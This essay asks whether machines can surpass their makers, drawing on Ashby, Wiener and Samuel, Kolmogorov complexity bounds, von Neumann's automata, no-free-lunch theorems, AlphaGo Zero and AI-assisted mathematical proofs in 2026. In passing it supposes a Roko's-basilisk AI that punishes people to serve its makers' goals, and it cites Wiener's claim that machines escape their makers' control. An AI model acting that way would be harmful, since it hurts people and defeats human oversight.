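Whether it could work depends partly on time. Under Ashby's theorem, the conditions will hold if his machine settles down, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so soon, or ever. Ashby raised this difficulty himself, using a chessboard with ten white men and ten black men, each with six possible moves. He counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and said that a machine examining a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides.

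This is a mistake, because chess players move one piece at a time. If a player has about 60 moves to choose from at each turn, there are 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences of four moves, and the machine would get through them in 13 seconds. His general worry is still sound, because each further move multiplies the number of sequences by 60.

Ashby's best answer was that many problems can be split into parts and solved one part at a time. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, with a hundred possibilities for each. No conceivable machine could try all 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But if each component can be tested separately, there are only 100,000 tests to do, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Past knowledge also narrows a search, as does working on a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and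 paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

People have to find out case by case how far economies, or minds, can be divided into separate parts in this way. Ashby admitted this, and claimed only that the enormous number of combinations was not enough to discredit his method. So he answered critics who think a machine can't exceed its designer's ability, but gave little reason to expect any particular machine to succeed. Kevin Kelly doubts whether humans can invent a better mind, and after Ashby's argument the remaining doubt is whether they can set up a search that finishes.

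### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave the field its name, used the program to attack the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective.

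Wiener described a simple game-playing program that scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and how freely the remaining pieces could move. The programmer sets the weight of each factor. A learning program periodically reviews the games it has on record, works out which weights best fit the won games, and continues playing with those weights. Checkers programs that learned this way could clearly beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. They were still clumsy at finishing a game, because most of them used the same strategy from beginning to end.

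This is close to what Ashby asked for in 1952. The programmer chooses the factors, and the results of games determine their weights. The machine ends up judging positions better than its programmer could have specified, though only in terms of the factors it was given.

Wiener also concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Losing to a program at checkers does not establish that, because the loser may still be able to change the program. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) predicted that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, but added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily make it play worse. Wiener's stronger argument was that machines act so fast that people may be able to understand what they do only long after they have done it. If the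 owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he realises that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic is real or that the human will is an illusion.

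Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. He later praised Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed, noting that Wiener saw no great harm in computers there, unlike in later papers such as the one from 1960.

Samuel said that nothing comes out that has not gone in, even though his own program could beat him. He was talking about how a machine's behaviour originates, while Wiener was talking about how good it is. Samuel put in the factors, the rule for adjusting the weights and the means of recording games. Together with the games, these determined every move the program made, and they produced a better player than Samuel. His claim holds if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and its data, but not if it covers only what the programmer knew.

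Much the same is true of people. Turing asked who could be certain that his original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by his teachers. Nobody concludes from this that pupils cannot surpass their teachers, and accepting that they can doesn't require believing in magic or denying the human will.

Samuel's account doesn't make the basilisk less worrying either. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Roko's AI likewise wouldn't need a wicked will of its own to do harm. It would punish people as a means to the human goals its makers gave it, and Samuel's term for its intention to punish would be a subsidiary intention, derived from theirs.

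### What Deep Blue's authors gave up

By 2008 Yudkowsky was using Deep Blue as evidence that people can make something better than themselves. His essay *Building Something Smarter* defends this view as neither paradoxical nor new. He argues that a programmer cannot store a good move for every chess position, because there are far too many positions. Even if that were possible, the program would only play the moves the programmer thought good, so it would play no better than the programmer. To get a stronger player, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves, along with a standard for recognising them, and let the machine choose the moves.

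A designer who builds a machine that plays better than they do cannot know its exact moves in advance. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment, explains why. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, without a computer's help, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. This holds only for games too complicated for perfect play, since two perfect players of tic-tac-toe can predict each other's moves even though neither is better.

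The designer still knows something about the result, just as a spectator can expect Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves. Yudkowsky quotes a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, as saying that people run a program only when they know something important about its output but not the output itself. One reader objected that people also use computers to print the numbers from 1 to 100. Herreshoff's remark is too strong as a rule about all programs, but it fits programs that are meant to outdo their designers.

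In a game like chess, if the production claim is false and someone builds a player stronger than himself, then the prediction claim must be true, and he cannot foresee all of that player's moves, at least without a computer's help. If he could foresee every move, the machine would be no better than he is. The unpredictability of advanced machines is therefore a consequence of building something better than the designer, not a reason to think that nobody can build it.

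Chess makes the designer's part unusually easy, because a beginner can recognise checkmate as reliably as a grandmaster can. Checking a proof is also often far easier than finding one, and an engineer who could not have designed a bridge can still measure whether it sags. In such cases people can set a standard they could not meet themselves. It is much harder to define a good economic policy or a wise decision, and a search can only be as good as the test used to judge its results. For example, a government could meet all three of Ashby's conditions for a society by locking up the unemployed and no longer counting them, and his machine would have no basis for rejecting that solution.

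## Does mathematics limit what a program can produce?

Mathematicians have proved that, for computer programs, an effect cannot have much more of a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity than its total cause. This closely resembles Descartes's principle. Some people have concluded from it that no program can write a program more intelligent than itself. If they were right, the production claim would be proved, at least for machines.

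### A bound on what a program can write

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, gives the complexity of n ones as about log₂(n) bits plus a fixed number for the loop, so a million ones need about 20 bits plus the loop. The result of a million coin tosses usually has no pattern, so the shortest program that outputs it is about as long as the result itself.

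Chaitin proves this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n−k bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

Programs are strings too. Suppose a program p takes no input and outputs a successor s. Then

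K(s) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a fixed number of bits that is the same for every p and s. The proof is short:

1. Let q be the shortest program that prints the text of p. Its length is K(p).
2. Write a new program that runs q and then runs whatever q has printed. The extra instructions take c bits.
3. The new program outputs s and has length K(p) + c, so the shortest program for s cannot be longer than that.

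Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, used this result as an argument against recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better system, which in turn designs a better one. He was writing on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and put it without the constant: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." (A Turing machine is Turing's mathematical model of a computer.)

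The statement is false without the constant, as Peter de Blanc showed in the discussion that followed. He imagined a machine that copies itself but gives each copy a model number one higher than its own. The line of copies never ends, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the line must produce one more complex than itself.

However, the gain is tiny. The first machine and the number n are enough to specify the nth machine, so specifying the millionth takes only about 20 bits more than specifying the first, plus a small overhead. Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Mahoney later proved a similar logarithmic limit for self-improving programs. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

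Data from outside can raise the limit much further. If p reads some data x before it writes s, the same proof works once the new program also includes the shortest program for x:

K(s) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c.

Mahoney himself estimated that human genes contain about 10⁷ bits of information and that a brain can learn about 10⁹ bits. On those figures, people can learn a hundred times as much information as they inherit. Similarly, a training program of a few thousand lines can produce an AI model far more complex than itself, because the additional complexity comes from the training data. Thomas McCabe, another participant in the SL4 discussion, thought the issue was moot because any real device receives enormously complex input.

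The bound therefore applies to the program and its data together, just as Descartes's principle applies to the total cause. Even if complexity were the same as intelligence, the bound would allow a machine to be more intelligent than its programmers.

### Why complexity is not ability

Complexity is also a very poor measure of intelligence. A program that plays perfect chess could fit on a few pages. It would try every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. The search would eventually finish because the rules of chess don't let a game go on forever. Deep Blue was much more complicated and played worse chess.

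A file of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits, but it can't do anything.

The perfect chess program is useless in practice because it would take too long to run. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are at least about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Storing every position already assessed would save most of that time, but by Shannon's estimate the program might have to store about 10⁴³ positions. K doesn't account for running time or memory, which determine whether a program is usable.

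It also doesn't account for quantity. A billion PCs can do far more work than one, but McCabe pointed out that they are hardly more complex, because a program can describe one PC and add "make a billion of these".

People still use the bound to argue against self-improvement. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, answers an argument of this kind by a Twitter user called Anton. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. He argues that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity, and so must be more complex itself. He concludes that a program cannot output a more intelligent program, because it cannot output a more complex one.

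The post argues that a program can predict better without being more complex. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it correctly on the evidence. A bad reasoner can be far more complex, because a full description of it must include every mistake it makes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second, which is simpler and predicts better, calculates a parabola from only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

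Other commenters noted that Anton would be nearly right if the first program were already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor then couldn't be shorter, and if it were much longer, the first program couldn't write it without outside data. But as one commenter replied, a first AI written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program at its level, so it would have plenty of room to improve without becoming more complex.

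Another comment correctly notes that a program guaranteed to learn to predict every computable sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. The guarantee has to cover even sequences designed to defeat that program. People can't offer such a guarantee either, so a machine doesn't need one to outdo them.

Yampolskiy gives a different proof, without using K, that a program cannot improve itself. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. But this works only if whatever a program's product can do counts as something the program could already do. By that standard, Joseph Hoane could already play chess as well as Deep Blue, since he could help to build Deep Blue and copy its moves.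 The conclusion is then true by definition and gives no reason to doubt that Deep Blue could exist. With a time limit, the contradiction disappears, because the rewritten program may solve in an hour a problem that would have taken the original a million years.

### Yudkowsky's 400-bit civilisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, answered people who thought the bound meant an AI could not improve without a constant supply of outside information. He imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of their competition. However intricate the winner's biology, its complexity is no greater than the program's.

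Yudkowsky then imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which intelligent life evolves, spreads and shares its discoveries for trillions of years. The whole civilisation has a complexity of 400 bits. The programmer is far more complex, because picking out one particular human brain takes many more bits. But Yudkowsky thinks the civilisation would obviously be more powerful. He calls the idea that a builder must be as smart as whatever it builds the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry.

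A more careful argument for the importance of complexity uses the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all programs, and one that does it for every program up to a certain size must itself be about that complex. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't follow that a machine becomes better at mathematics by becoming more complex, because "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would make it more complex without improving its mathematics.

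Some of his readers thought he was attacking a silly argument, since humans and AI systems do get information from their senses. Others doubted his suggestion that a few hundred bits could specify our universe, because its initial state might need many more, but a larger number would not change his point.

A reader corrected Yudkowsky, who had written that he would drop dead of shock if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for every machine with up to 50. The reader showed that such a machine exists. Of all the machines with up to 50 states that eventually stop, one runs the longest. A larger machine can contain that one, count its steps, and then run any other small machine for the same number of steps. If the other machine hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

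Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that even a superintelligence would have no reasonable way to find this 500-state machine. So a fairly simple machine can have an astonishing ability, but nobody can build it because nobody can tell which machine it is. The bound on K doesn't address the difficulty that remained after Ashby's argument, which was whether people can set up a search that finishes.

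Yudkowsky argued that a mind could learn any mathematics by simulating an equally large universe that it could learn by looking at the stars. A reader objected that a mind with limited computing power might get proofs from the outside world that it could check but could never have found itself. Yudkowsky answered that his discussion assumed unlimited computing power. No real machine has that, so real machines may gain more from the outside world than his argument suggests.

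### What computing adds

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure information in a way that accounts for this limit. They begin with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of chess and the learning method are simple, so by the bound on K the trained player has low complexity. Yet it plays better than any human, and its learned settings take up megabytes. With unlimited computing power, a description of AlphaZero's training would be as good as the trained player, but in practice it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips to produce the player from the description.

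The paper defines two quantities for an observer with a limited time T. Of all the programs that can make predictions about the data within that time, one has the smallest total of its own length plus the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure the observer can learn. The number of leftover bits is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to the observer.

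Computation can increase both. Cryptographers use generators that turn a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, and they believe no reasonably fast program can tell the result from true randomness. The long string's complexity is only about k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator adds nearly n−k bits of apparent information for an observer without time for a huge search. All of it looks like noise, so this doesn't yet show that computation can create anything worth learning.

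Their experiments are better evidence of that. They used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, in which every cell changes according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict how a row would look after 48 steps. Although the rules are equally short, the models learned very different amounts from them. They quickly learned the little there was to learn from rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and kept improving slowly with rule 54, acquiring a lot of structure.

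The models also learned methods that the data-generating program did not contain. In one experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols by following a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model could not look up the hidden probabilities as the program did, so it learned to estimate them from the sequence so far.

The paper compares this to an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to solve the crime. A model trained to predict human writing may therefore need abilities that the writers did not use. This weakens the argument that a system learning from people can at best match them.

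However, these tasks are small and artificial, and Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is useful. They conjecture, without proof, that there is no fixed limit on how far the structure can exceed the program that generated the data. Although epiplexity is an improved measure of complexity, it does not rise steadily with ability. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power learned more and more patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that worked through the steps one by one did better, but its epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because it had found the simple rule.

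### What Chaitin's theorem limits

Chaitin also proved a limit on what a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, can prove about complexity. For any such theory that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and proves only truths, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

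The proof adapts a paradox about the phrase "the smallest positive integer that cannot be defined in fewer than a billion characters", which seems to define that number in far fewer than a billion characters. Chaitin replaces the phrase with a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular string has complexity greater than L, and then prints that string. The program needs the axioms, a way of checking proofs and the number L, which takes only about log₂(L) bits. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program shorter than L bits can print. So the program never finds one, which means no such proof exists.

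According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models contain terabytes of information. So a company can't prove that its model's complexity exceeds even a million bits, though it very probably does.

Chaitin's theorem limits what a creator can prove about a product's complexity, but it doesn't stop anyone from making complex things. Someone who tosses a coin a million times will almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of more than 999,900 bits, because the chance of falling short is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰. But they can't prove that the string is that complex.

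Chaitin's own interpretation sounds more like the production claim. He said that a theory with n bits of axioms cannot prove that anything has a complexity greater than n plus a constant, and elsewhere compared this to being unable to get "a twenty-pound theorem" out of ten pounds of axioms. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that the limit does not measure a theory's power, because it depends on the system used to number programs. For any theory, he can construct a legitimate numbering that makes the limit zero. He also cites an earlier result that infinitely many theories of different strengths, between ordinary arithmetic and set theory, share the same limit.

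In any case, complexity is rarely what a creator wants to prove something about. One can prove that the exhaustive search plays perfect chess, for example. (Whether a system can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound is a separate problem, called the Löbian obstacle.)

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, thought the production claim might be true of simple machines and false of complicated ones. In lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he contrasted two intuitions that both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, since it needs a description of each part as well as the equipment to make it. But living things make copies of themselves, and through evolution they have had descendants much more elaborate than they were. By "complication" he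 meant how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, which is much closer to ability than K is.

At first, it seems that a machine could not even copy itself. Sipser illustrates the problem in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT, with a factory that makes factories. To copy itself, the factory would seem to need to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include the description, and so on forever.

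In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann avoids this regress by using the description twice. He imagines machines floating among a large supply of simple parts. Machine A builds whatever a description specifies, and machine B copies descriptions. A controller, C, has A build the new machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the description specifies A, B and C, the three together reproduce themselves. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B can copy it without interpreting it.

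Sipser does the same thing in English with the sentence "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole text again.

Besides copying itself, von Neumann's machine can build an additional machine if its instruction describes one. A random change to this part of the instruction passes to the machine's descendants, like a mutation. The constructor, A, can also build something larger and more complicated than itself, because the complexity comes from the instruction.

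Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make equally or more complicated ones, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that this threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that nobody knew how to measure complication. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the threshold was his real interest. He considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it.

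*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) makes the idea precise with a measure called generation rank. It proves that the rank usually falls from parent to offspring, but a parent whose rank reaches a certain threshold can avoid the loss.

Chaitin suggested that Kolmogorov complexity might be the measure von Neumann had been looking for. It seems a bad fit, because it hardly rises over successive generations of machines that receive nothing from outside, so it could not show any explosion. The number of parts, which von Neumann mentioned as the crudest possible measure, can grow without limit.

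People are presumably above the threshold, since they can build almost anything if they have good enough instructions. Von Neumann's result shows that a machine can construct something more complicated than itself, but his machine A has to be given its instructions, so somebody, or some process of trial and error, still has to find the design.

### No free lunch

Mathematicians have also proved limits on trial and error. Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Someone who opens the boxes one at a time will find a coin in the first box in four of the eight arrangements, within two boxes in six, and within three in seven. No strategy for choosing the next box can improve on this, because the opened boxes give no information about the rest.

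David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average. The average covers every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of options, and counts each way equally. This is the best known of the "no-free-lunch" theorems.

The AI researcher François Chollet uses the theorem in a wider case against an intelligence explosion, arguing that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yampolskiy uses it to argue that searching through all possible designs for a better mind would take too much computing, because nobody has any information that would narrow the search.

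If the theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out human intelligence. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than mice or random guessing. They do better on the problems they meet because the world has regularities they can learn. A superintelligence, by the usual definition, only has to beat people in domains of interest, which are not an even mixture of all possible problems.

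A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an event has happened on s out of n occasions. If its chance of happening is fixed but unknown, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability that it will happen next time is (s+1)/(n+2). After 98 sunrises in 98 mornings, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow is therefore 99/100. But if every sequence of sunrises and failures is equally likely, as in the even mixture, the probability is 1/2, however many sunrises there have been.

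Before the first of twenty mornings, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/21 to twenty sunrises in a row. The even mixture gives about one in a million, so Laplace's rule does about 50,000 times better if the sun does rise every day. If the sun rises on only ten of the mornings, in no particular order, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence a probability of about one in 3.9 million, which is worse than the even mixture by a factor of less than four. Most possible sequences are irregular like this, which is why the rule has no advantage in an average over all of them.

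Yampolskiy's use of the theorem has the same weakness, because people who look for better designs have information to narrow the search. They know some mathematics, they can study brains and existing programs, and they can test whether one design works better than another. The theorem does imply that no system can be good at everything without making assumptions about the world, but a machine can start with different assumptions from ours, or learn better ones from data. Our assumptions came from natural selection, and the theorem gives no reason to think they are the best possible.

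## Have AI systems already gone beyond the people who made them?

The production claim is false because it covers every maker and every ability, and chess programs that outplay the people who made them are clear exceptions. Without such exceptions, it could have been true as a generalisation from experience, even if no theorem established it. No theorem forbids running a mile in under three minutes, for example, but nobody has done it and few people expect anyone to. The record of AI systems is more useful for testing narrower claims, such as that a machine can't surpass the people it learns from, or can't surpass humanity as a whole.

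### Machines that learned by playing

A grandmaster helped develop Deep Blue, but Samuel's checkers program, which is almost forty years older, had much less help. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction (it is better to have more pieces than the opponent) and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but he did not tell it how much each feature mattered or even whether the feature was good or bad.

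The program scored positions with weighted features, as Wiener described. After scoring one, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions likely to result, which usually gave a better estimate because less of the game remained uncertain. If the two scores differed, it changed the weights to bring the first closer to the second. Samuel had one copy, Alpha, do this while playing against another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, which gave Alpha a stronger opponent.

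Samuel was not a checkers champion, so a program could beat him and still be far from the best. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a much improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a similar idea for the board game go and went much further. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random play, with the rules but no human games. Its neural network estimates, for any position, how promising each move is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. The program plays itself with those moves, and the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner, so the next search starts from better estimates.

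After playing 4.9 million games of go against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Lee Sedol, so the company had made a program that none of its staff could match. AlphaGo Zero also went beyond what people had learned in more than two thousand years of playing go, without training on any human games.

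People did supply the rules of go, which settle who has won as exactly as checkmate does in chess.

### Can an imitator surpass the people it imitates?

Language models are first trained to predict what people have written, but a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with chess. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on transcripts of games between weak online players rated no higher than 1,000. The model reached a rating of about 1,500. On the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

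The explanation is how the model picks its moves. If it assigns move i the probability pᵢ, it plays that move with a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, while 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. At T = 1 the model plays each move as often as those players do, so it makes a mistake 60% of the time. At T = 0.1 it plays the best move about 90% of the time, and as T approaches zero that rate approaches 100%.

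A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Weak players all make mistakes, but often different ones, so the vote removes many of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that low-temperature sampling can make a model outperform every expert in its data. But the vote can't remove a mistake that most players share. If the most popular move in the example had been a blunder, lowering the temperature would have made the model blunder every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and the researchers think this was because their play was less varied.

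So the chess model shows that an imitator can surpass individual people it imitates. It doesn't show that the model could beat all those players if they voted on every move, since the model's advantage comes from approximating such a vote.

In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the chess case "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In skill selection, different experts are good at different things, and the model learns which of them to follow on each question. In skill generalisation, it combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could. A simple vote could not do that, because there might be no right answer among the votes. The researchers used simulated experts who drew on an artificial network of facts, and found that variety in the data helped. The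 experiment isolates these effects well, but it cannot show how much each contributes to a model trained on most of the internet.

Today's leading models also learn by more than imitation. After training them on text, companies train them further by trial and error, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. This later stage is more like AlphaGo Zero's training than the text stage is.

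### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test than chess against weak players, because nobody has solved them, including the people whose writing the model learned from. AI systems solved a great many of them in 2026, with very different amounts of human help.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs when n is large. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

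In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. This suggests that the discovery took more than the kind of blind search Yudkowsky once saw in Deep Blue.

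The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes to a random model in which each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln(x). The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n is about as close to the expected number as it would be in that model.

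People contributed a lot to this proof. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% by building on decades of mathematicians' work. Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, then spent weeks on it with Claude. He chose the direction, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Alpöge says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including parts in which he says he is not an expert.

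When Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody was going to read it all. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separately written checkers accepted the reasoning. One of these checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

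Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A version of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote with Claude, also passed. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a working draft of 265 pages, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and says they won't be satisfied until they do.

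Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The problem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but the two calculations still differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of them. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to compute the permanent by addition and multiplication.

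Anthropic's paper proves that for an n×n table the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because any polynomial nᵏ equals 2 to the power of k·log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n for any k. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

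People did much less in this case. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. When Anthropic released the proof, no mathematician had checked the whole argument by hand. Aaronson considers the Lean versions of both proofs a stricter check than journals normally require. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the work goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

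The same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Finding such a method had been a major open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana had spent about two years on it. The three said the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument and make it simpler and clearer.

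### Where people are still level or ahead

Companies announce successes, so a list of solved problems exaggerates how reliable their systems are. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. A success rate under 10% is still remarkable for problems no one else had solved.

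The largest problem in the field, whether P equals NP, is also still open. If P equals NP, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow tells anyone who expects AI to settle the question soon, "don't hold your breath". Aaronson is less sure, and says nobody knows whether a proof will come tomorrow or in a year.

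Ordinary paid work is a better test of general ability. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so it still fell short on most projects.

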